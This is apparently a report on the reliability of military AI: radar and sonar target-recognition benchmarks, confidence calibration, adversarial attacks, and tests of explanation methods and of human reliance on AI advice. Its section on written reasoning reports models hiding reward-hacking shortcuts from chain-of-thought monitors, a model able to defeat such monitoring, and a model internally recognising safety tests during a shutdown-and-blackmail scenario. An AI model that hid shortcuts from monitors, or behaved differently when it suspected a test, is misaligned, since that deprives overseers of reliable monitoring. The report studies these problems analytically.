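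For example, if a network makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 400 with 70% confidence and 50% accuracy, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A network's accuracy does not determine how well it is calibrated.

### Why 99% on MSTAR means so little

The old benchmark is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. In its standard test, networks train on images of ten types of military vehicle taken at a downward angle of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. They have scored about 99% for years. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, although most of its public images come from a single grassy location. The standard test also cannot measure a false-alarm rate,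 because every image contains one of the ten vehicles.

A network can do well on MSTAR even when the vehicles are blacked out. Shaya blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 chip, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a modern network on these frames. It classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The same network scored 99.1% with the whole chip.

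Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with warning in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were exploiting ground that looked the same in the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to divide the credit for a label between the vehicle and its surroundings. They traced the problem partly to similarities between the two sets in ground texture and in the contrast between vehicle and ground. Heat maps had also highlighted the background. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reported that networks did better when they trained on the vehicle alone.

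In Shaya's experiment, accuracy was 73.3% with only the background visible and 98.5% with only a square around the vehicle visible. The background alone is therefore often enough to identify the target, so a score of 99% can't show whether a network has learned to recognise tanks. The 73.3% doesn't measure how much a network that sees the whole chip relies on the background, because that network may use the vehicle instead. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya describes, comes closer to measuring that reliance. They removed the background from the test images of a network already trained on whole chips, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Some of that fall may have occurred simply because the network hadn't been trained on images of vehicles against a black field.

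### A larger benchmark and a much larger drop

ATRNet-STAR is an attempt to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, hired 40 types of civilian vehicle and flew a radar drone over them in a city, a factory, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil. They varied the radar's downward angle, its direction from the vehicle, its frequency band and its polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves). They also moved the vehicles off the centre of the image chips. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

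Liu and colleagues compared ten classification methods on several splits of the data. For the first row below, they split the images at random. For each of the other rows, they changed one condition between training and testing. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| New frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
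| New polarisation | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steeper view (from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| New and more cluttered scenes | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from new directions | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The first figure probably overstates performance, since a random split can put near-copies of an image in both the training and test sets. Smaller training sets can't be the main reason for the lower figures, because the tests of polarisation and of steeper views used the same number of training images, but their best results were 84.6% and 43.1%.

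Performance on the ordinary test, a random split, was also a poor guide to performance on the harder ones. The method that ranked last of the ten on the random split, with 76.4%, ranked first when the vehicles faced new directions. The method that ranked first on new scenes had ranked fifth on the random split.

Finding vehicles was as sensitive to changed conditions as identifying them. Liu and colleagues measured detection with average precision, which combines how many vehicles a system finds with how many of its detections are correct. They counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one enough. The best result was 95.5% on the random split and 37.2% in new scenes. When systems trained at 15° had to find vehicles at 60°, the best scored 9.9%.

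The mild drop for a new frequency band is weak evidence that a network will work on a different radar, because both antennas flew on the same kind of drone over the same places and little changed except the frequency. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, describes radar images as highly sensitive to resolution and to differences between sensors. Liu and colleagues collected some satellite images of the same vehicles but have left that comparison for a later version.

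ATRNet-STAR does not test recognition of vehicle variants, such as a tank with extra armour or a truck with a different body. Some MSTAR tests do, and Liu and colleagues say that many methods have reached peak performance on them. But the surroundings change little in those tests, so a network might score well by recognising the background instead of the vehicle.

### What causes the drop

Shaya repeated the scene test with a single network, which makes the causes of the result easier to separate. The network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the scenes where it had trained, but 22.8% in the new scenes. Blacking out everything outside a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised its score in the new scenes by eight percentage points to 30.8%. The background had therefore been causing some of the network's errors.

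That leaves most of the drop unexplained, because even the network that saw only the squares fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Part of the reason may be that roughly two-thirds of each square was still ground, since the squares were 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was about 45. The new scenes also had buildings and trees that hid parts of the vehicles or added reflections, so the network would still fail in cities even if it no longer relied on background.

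Training on more radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data, in this case about 180,000 radar images, before developers adapt it to a task. On MSTAR it matched Shaya's ordinary network at 99.1%. With the vehicle removed it still scored 79.2%, six points more than the ordinary network, so it was better at classifying images from evidence other than the vehicle. In new scenes, Shaya found it worse than the ordinary network and Liu and colleagues found it slightly better, but both results were under 25%.

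Shaya also measured how accuracy changed with viewing angle, using 230 training images per vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Using more images at every angle might, but Shaya didn't test this.

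An army's library of reference images will usually have gaps, which can cause errors that ordinary tests miss. Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15° and 60° for 30 vehicle types, but only at 15° for another ten. At 60°, the networks correctly identified 68.6% of the first group and only 9.0% of the second. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding those images for most types made recognition of the others worse. Nearly all the errors named one of the 30 types with training images at 60°, so the networks seem to have learned that anything viewed from that angle must be one of them.

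Someone using such a network would see it do fairly well on most vehicles but would get no warning that it does poorly on the rest. Shaya calls the errors confident, although the results show only which labels the networks chose, not how confident they were. The networks also had no option to answer "unknown". Shaya suggests a simple remedy that doesn't require a better network. Because the radar's angle is always known, software can check how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

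### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental targeting model. The model performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the model's accuracy on this data was perhaps 25%, although its confidence was 90%.

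These are round figures from a talk, with no sample size. They show that a severe failure happened, but not how often such failures happen. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show which change caused the failure, though Shaya's results make the angle a plausible cause.

Simpson blamed the training data. Poor data explains the low accuracy but not the high confidence, because a well-calibrated model with the same training would have reported about 25% confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident because of how they are trained. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%, so training can keep lowering it by raising the model's confidence long after the model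 has learned to predict the right labels.

Developers often correct a network's overconfidence after training by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on held-out data and scaling the confidence down. If those data come from the old conditions, the correction is right only for those conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* finds that existing methods for adapting a network to new conditions assume too high an accuracy there. It proposes estimating the accuracy from unlabelled images of the new setting and adjusting the confidence to match. An army may not have such images when it first needs the system.

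Military Times cited the case again in 2026 as a result from "real conditions", although Defense One had described it as a test. A National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force examined whether the service's test centre could evaluate AI rigorously. It gave no universal number of tests that would be enough, and said the number depends on the end user as much as on developers and testers.

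Another response is to generate the missing images. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes an Air Force Research Laboratory funding call for ways to train recognition software on synthetic targets so that it performs well on real ones. Synthetic images could cover angles that no aircraft has flown, but they introduce another distribution shift because simulated radar images differ from measured ones. Only tests on real targets can show whether the added coverage outweighs that shift.

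### Mines on sonar images

Sonar has similar problems and even less data. To hunt for mines, navies survey the seabed with side-scan sonar, which builds images from echoes, and operators then search the images for suspicious objects. In *Deep Mix*, Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues (2025) tried to automate part of this work with 1,299 Finnish Navy images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks in the Baltic Sea.

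The researchers trained several networks, combined the best ones, and used another network to set the weight of each. After they merged mines and mine-like objects into one class, the best combination labelled 73.29% of the images correctly. They divided the images into ten parts and used each part once as the test set, which is a sensible method for a small collection.

Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation at the University of Turku, judges that these models were not reliable enough for operational use. The 2025 paper had concluded, more optimistically, that even processed sonar images could help mine hunters. Both can be true, because software that speeds up a first look may still be too unreliable for declaring a shipping lane safe. Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge whether the models are fit for either task, because it counts a missed mine the same as a false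 alarm.

Vasankari attributes the failure mainly to the data. There were few images, and the system that produced them had already processed them and reduced their resolution. The recorded positions of the objects were also imprecise. This is plausible, but the collection contained only processed images, so the team couldn't measure how much the original recordings would have helped. Some mines may simply be very hard to tell from rocks.

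More images may be slow to arrive because, as *Synthetic side-scan sonar data for detecting mine-like contacts* (2024) points out, navies don't encounter many mines. Vasankari adds that navies waste some of the images they have. Sonar operators label objects in their daily work, but developers can't train on those labels unless the operators' systems save them in a usable form.

### Deliberate deception

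No opponent was trying to cause the failures described so far. Researchers usually study deception by making small, calculated digital changes to test images, often too small for a person to notice, and counting how many images the model still labels correctly.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on 500 MSTAR radar images, with and without alterations. The network labelled 90% of the unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under the strongest changes. When the changes had to resemble radar reflections that a real object could produce, its lowest accuracy was around 30%.

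Brignac and colleagues' defence uses a second network to generate new views of the object in each image, as if the radar had seen it from other angles. The classifier labels ten of these views, and a majority vote decides the final label. This brought accuracy back to about 94% for the first kind of change and to between 86% and 93% for the second. The result is promising, but the attacker designed the changes to fool the original classifier, without knowing about the defence. They leave the harder test, with an attacker who does know, to future work. Adding a trace of random noise to the unaltered images also raised accuracy from 90% to 99%, which suggests that the undefended network was weaker than it should have been.

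Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested networks against a stronger attacker, one with full knowledge of the network. They defended the networks by including deliberately altered images in training. On MSTAR, three networks trained this way scored 92% to 98% on unaltered images and 75% to 84% on altered ones. That is a large improvement on zero, but the networks still got one in every four to six altered images wrong. On a set of ship images, the same designs scored only 45% to 55% on unaltered images and 39% to 42% on altered ones.

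The 94% and 84% results are not evidence that the first defence is better, because the second faced an attacker who could adapt to it. Both experiments also altered the radar's image files rather than the vehicles themselves. A real opponent rarely has access to those files, so the tests are harsher than reality in one respect. But nets, decoys and smoke can change far more of a scene than a few faint pixels, and a defence against small, calculated changes may do nothing against a good decoy.

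### What secrecy hides

Armed forces may have much better data than the public does. Liu and colleagues say that MSTAR's owners never released all of its images, and Shaya says that the public doesn't have the collection details that might explain the background clues. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the shortage of public radar datasets to cost and the sensitivity of the data. ATRNet-STAR comes from a military university but contains only civilian vehicles. A classified library could hold many more types of tank, from more angles, and networks trained on it might lose far less accuracy in a new place. Maven's accuracy figures come from exercises, and outsiders can't compare them with these benchmarks.

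Secret data can also be poor, however. The Finnish Navy's images were real operational material, but they were few and degraded. The Air Force's model failed for lack of suitable images. During ten days in Ukraine in July 2025, Vasankari met only a few companies that said they were collecting data from the front to improve their models, though others may have kept quiet because the subject was sensitive.

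Secrecy needn't prevent the most useful checks. Shaya's tests with the vehicle removed and with the background removed take two extra training runs. A classified programme could do both and show a cleared reviewer the scores, along with results for a new place and a new angle, without releasing any images.

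## Laboratory tests of explanation methods

An explanation of a network's output can be wrong, just as the output can. Suppose a network labels a vehicle as a tank, and a heat map highlights the turret. To check whether the map is faithful, a tester would have to know what determined the label, which is what the map was supposed to reveal. Asking an expert whether the map looks right doesn't help much, because the expert knows where the tank is but not what the network used. If the network had learned to respond to mud, a faithful map would highlight the mud and look wrong to the expert.

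Researchers have found some indirect ways to test faithfulness. They can delete whatever the explanation highlights and see whether the output changes. They can scramble the network and see whether the explanation changes. Or they can train a network to rely on a known shortcut and see whether the method finds it.

### Testing one heat map of a tank

Suppose the network gives a photograph a "tank" score of 0.9. In a deletion test, the tester paints over the turret with foliage copied from elsewhere in the picture and runs the network again. If the score falls to 0.3, the turret probably mattered. But painting over anything might lower the score, so the tester should also cover patches of the same size that the explanation map rated unimportant. If covering a patch of bare field lowers the score to 0.4, most of the fall came from the painting itself rather than the loss of the turret.

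To test the whole map, software removes the pixels in order, brightest on the map first, and records the score after each removal. Suppose the score is 0.9 with nothing removed, 0.3 with a quarter of the pixels gone, and 0.1 from the halfway point onwards. The area under that curve is 0.25. If removing pixels in random order lowers the score steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, the area is 0.5, so the map's ranking of the pixels is much better than chance. The 2018 RISE paper proposed this measure. RISE works by hiding parts of the image, so the measure somewhat favours it.

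Deleting parts of a picture makes it unlike any the network saw in training, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone. This may have happened in Belloni and colleagues' radar experiment. Retraining the network on the altered pictures, as Shaya did, rules out this cause but produces a different network.

Redundant clues cause a worse problem. A network might score 0.9 if a picture contains a barrel, churned mud, or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. When both are present, covering only one doesn't change the score. A tester who covers one thing at a time will conclude that neither matters and reject a map that correctly highlights both. Covering pairs of patches would solve this case, but a picture cut into 50 patches has 1,225 pairs, and some networks may have three or four interchangeable clues.

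In a randomisation test, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, which makes its labels worthless. If the explanation map still traces the outline of the tank, the outline came from the photograph and not from anything the network learned. The test is easy to run. It can rule a method out but cannot show that it is accurate, because a map that changes when the weights are randomised may still be wrong about the trained network.

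Of the laboratory tests, planting a shortcut in the training data comes closest to giving the tester a correct explanation to check against. The tester adds a small white square to one corner of every training photograph of a tank, and to no others, then trains the network. Next, the tester adds the square to photographs of lorries to see whether the network has learned to rely on it. If the network classifies the lorries as tanks, the tester generates a heat map for each photograph and counts how many highlight the corner.

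The tester also needs a second network, trained on photographs in which the square appears equally often with every kind of vehicle and so carries no information. If a method highlights the corner in 95 of 100 maps from the faulty network but also in 60 of 100 maps from the sound one, the highlighting is only weak evidence of a fault. Passing both parts of the test shows only that a method can find a small, sharp object away from the vehicle. Real shortcuts can be spread across the whole picture, as when all the tank photographs come from an overcast week, and a heat map has no obvious way to show that the network is relying on a slight greyness in every pixel.

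### The sanity checks of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) made the randomisation test well known. They randomised image networks one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, kept producing much the same maps after the layers that decide the label were randomised. The paper compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

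Plain Grad-CAM passed, as did maps of the simple gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The result therefore counts only against the particular methods that failed. It remains useful as a warning against judging maps by how they look. People had found the failed maps convincing because they traced objects crisply, but a filter that uses no information from the network can do that too.

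### What Shapley values cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that covers a whole family of methods. Feature attribution means giving each input a number for its contribution to the output, and the theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input x and its average output over some baseline inputs X:

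φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f(X)

An explanation method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the contribution that input's function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one. Advocates usually present these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

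The theorem is about what a user can infer from the numbers. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the "tank" score would change if the ground were slightly brighter. The analyst sees only the contribution of brightness and must decide between "the score is sensitive to it" and "the score is not". Let the sensitivity of the analyst's rule be its chance of being right when the score does respond, and its specificity the chance of being right when the score doesn't, each taken over the worst case among all models that behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

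specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based only on the contributions can guarantee anything better.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose the input is the brightness of the ground, which is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Network A gives a score of 0.3 at every brightness. Network B's score is 0.3 at a brightness of 0, falls to 0.1 at 0.4, then rises steeply to 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.6. Contributions must add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, so brightness gets 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in both networks. Yet raising the brightness from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves A's score unchanged and raises B's by 0.1. An analyst who takes a contribution of zero to mean that brightness is irrelevant would therefore be wrong about B. The error arises because the baseline brings in the network's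 behaviour far from the photograph, which has no bearing on how small changes to the photograph affect the score.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the small range the analyst is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes some that bend as network B does. Ordinary neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the analyst can tell from the contributions how the output will change.

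SHAP isn't always wrong, but for any contribution it reports, there are models that behave in opposite ways and would receive the same number, so the analyst can't tell from the number alone which kind of model this is. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and networks as awkward as B may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and compared the real effect with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on which direction would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient could do better. On images, every method they tried, including LIME, was comparable to guessing.

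The image result is limited evidence against the explanation methods because each feature was a single pixel, and commanders don't need to know what would happen if one pixel were darker. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, but these experiments don't show how badly the methods do on a feature as large as a gun barrel.

Defenders of SHAP can also say that it correctly answers a different question. In the earlier example with a barrel and tracks, the barrel's Shapley share was 0.5, but hiding the barrel and leaving the tracks lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, a fall of 0.6. Both figures are right. The Shapley share is a fair division of credit, while the fall of 0.6 is the effect to expect if a tarpaulin covers the barrel. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise deciding exactly what the question is, then running the model many times with only that one thing changed. An army that can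 run its own software can do this easily, but its testers must first think of the conditions to test, such as mud.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. It applies when inputs tend to occur together, as turrets and tracks do. Two training runs can then produce equally accurate networks, one relying more on turrets and the other more on tracks. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance must put turrets first for one network and tracks first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. No method can therefore produce rankings that are faithful, stable and also complete, which here means that they order every pair of inputs without ties.

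When a developer is debugging one network, the explanation should change when the network does. The theorem matters more to anyone who treats the ranking as a fact about tanks, or who keeps using an old explanation after the network has been retrained. The changes in credit can be large. For boosted decision trees, a common kind of model for tables, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the credit given to two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input gets more than five times the credit of the other. Measurements led to a correction in that formula. It was derived for trees, so deep networks may behave differently.

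### What the radar explanations found

Radar research supplies the best military example of explanation methods finding a real fault, in effect an unintended shortcut in the MSTAR dataset. Li and colleagues' Shapley values and other researchers' heat maps both pointed to the background in MSTAR images. The theorem shows that Shapley values alone can't establish that the classifiers relied on the background. Experiments that removed the vehicle or the ground and measured accuracy confirmed that they did, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test.

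This is good evidence that explanations help with debugging. Researchers used them to decide where to look, the removal tests were quick, and training on the vehicle alone improved results.

It is much weaker evidence that the methods are accurate in general. A method that attributed every radar network's decisions to the background would also have been right about MSTAR. To rule this out, researchers would have to apply the same method to networks they had trained to ignore the ground, as in the test with the white square. A correct finding about a whole dataset also does not show that the map of a single image is accurate. The background might deserve a third of the credit on average, while the map for one tank image gives it far too much or too little.

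In Shaya's tests, hiding the background recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost in new scenes, so the fault that the explanations found was not the main reason for failure there. A heat map may not reveal some of the other errors. If the training images include no steep-angle views of a vehicle type, a network might mislabel that vehicle even while relying on the right part of the image. The map could then accurately highlight the vehicle, and an officer who took this as a sign that the label was correct would be misled.

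### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The largest military effort to improve on this was DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to make models more explainable without losing much accuracy, and to help users understand the models, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams worked on analysing data such as images and video, and others on autonomous systems.

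The teams pursued several of the approaches already described. They changed deep networks to make their internal features easier to name, built models that people could read from the start, and probed finished networks from outside, as black boxes. The programme produced RISE and a good deal of work on showing why a simulated agent chose one action over another.

Gunning and colleagues, who included two of the programme's managers, reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). They found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also reported that training a model to explain itself sometimes improved its performance, which supports Rudin's doubts that making a model explainable must reduce its accuracy. The programme's many experiments with users mainly tested whether explanations helped people. An unfaithful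 explanation can still help people if it happens to steer them towards the right answer.

Software is the most visible survivor of the programme, which ended with a public collection of code, papers and data called the Explainable AI Toolkit. The American company Kitware has continued to develop its package for making heat maps, and the Pentagon's AI office has included the package among its tools for testing models. Adoption by testers and developers, who can check a heat map by running the model again, doesn't amount to approving a weapon because its explanations are good.

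### Whether written reasoning matches what drives the answer

Since then, ordinary prose has become the most common kind of explanation. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a planning assistant might compare two routes in several paragraphs and then recommend the northern one.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer differs from a rationale written afterwards, because the model computes its answer partly from the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the text as part of the computation, much like the activity inside the network. Training rewards the final answer and doesn't normally reward or penalize the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave, and software can scan for them. The argument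 gives a reason to expect some faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the text includes everything that mattered, since the network also computes a great deal between one word and the next.

Planted shortcuts can also be used to test a model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and a quiz with hints is very different from a staff exercise. But a military planning assistant could fail in the same way. If its file reveals that the commander prefers the northern route, the assistant may recommend that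 route because of the preference but cite only bridges and fuel.

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that does nothing except pass the tests.

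*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage from the report that gives the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages measure different things, but they can be combined. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

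Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the earlier drop. But the comparison covers only two small runs and depends on Google's method of spotting shortcuts from the solution alone. If that method missed some kinds of shortcut, the true shares could be higher or lower.

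The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training against its monitors for this reason, and quotes Google's view that monitoring the reasoning is among its most effective techniques. A defence ministry could make this mistake without noticing if it rewarded a planning model for reasoning that military lawyers liked to read. That would train the explanation instead of the plan, and the explanations would probably improve faster than the plans.

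Models also differ in how well they can manipulate their reasoning when they have an incentive to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this limited control as reassuring, because a model that can't steer its reasoning will have difficulty disguising it. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. On thezvi's reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro's successor, Argon, can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning if it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

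More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A faithfulness test on an older model is therefore poor evidence about a newer one, even from the same company.

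### Turning internal activity into text

If a model's reasoning leaves things out, researchers can try to read the network's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the language model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's internal activity at some point in a text and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions.

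The idea is that a description from which the numbers can be recovered must contain much of the information in them. But people may not interpret that information correctly. Training could lead the two copies to use wording as a private code, or to surround a true statement with false ones that don't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so they tested the descriptions separately. They found that in three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

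They also ran a version of the planted-shortcut test by asking AI agents to investigate what was wrong with a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents without them. This is stronger evidence than plausible examples because the agents had a right answer to find, although a fault that researchers install may be easier to detect than one that develops unnoticed.

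Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to look for the model's unexpressed beliefs. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning a test. But the tool's descriptions of its internal activity referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, although in most of them the model almost never said it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers checked such findings with other methods. This is a problem for military buyers because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in the operation the test represents.

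Some researchers are much more hopeful about understanding networks in detail. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models have one main job, and estimates that about 90% do in the model Qwen3-32B. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but thinks enthusiasts have overstated it, partly because the 90% isn't measured in the same way as the much lower figures people compare it with. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of them combined to produce one recommendation.

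The large laboratories have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Smith and colleagues in December 2025, explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, which Lindsey describes as a shift towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect internal activity. Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

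Anthropic has access to all the weights and internal activity of the models it is judging. An army that rents a model through a company's servers, and sees only its text output, can't run a tool that needs this access unless the company runs it for the army.

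## Experiments on how people use AI advice and explanations

A faithful explanation doesn't help an analyst who ignores or misreads it, and a heat map that does well in laboratory tests may still persuade people to accept wrong labels. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve decisions, and the researchers who invent explanation methods seldom run such experiments.

### How rare these experiments are

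In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count the papers that had tested explanation methods on people. They spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers in English whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". The team read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

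This figure is best treated as a minimum. The search matched "human" or "user" near words such as "experiment", "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss papers that used the term "user study". *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on 1,626 people, but its abstract uses the term "user studies" and none of the listed phrases. The search also left out workshop papers, and the total of 18,254 includes some papers that didn't need a user test.

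Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated a method with users. The true share is uncertain, but on either count most methods are published without being tested on people. The tests that exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

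### Three conditions and some wrong advice

A good experiment compares people working alone, people with AI advice, and people with the same advice plus an explanation. Without the advice-only group, researchers can credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Nearly all of the six-point gain came from the prediction, so comparing only the first and last figures would give the explanation too much credit. The last 0.8 points were not statistically significant, and because the doctors went through the conditions in sequence, a small gain at the end could come from practice.

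Experiments must also include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice, so someone who followed it without looking at the patient would have got a perfect score.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, distinguishes it from mere reliance, which is only how far people follow the advice. The clearest method is to record a person's own answer, show the advice, and then record the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

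| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Too little reliance on the AI |
| AI wrong, person right | Over-reliance on the AI | Correct self-reliance |

Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The table gives the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of explanations for people who watch for cyber-attacks on drones, measures both and treats a fall in the share of wrong advice rejected as a possible sign of over-reliance.

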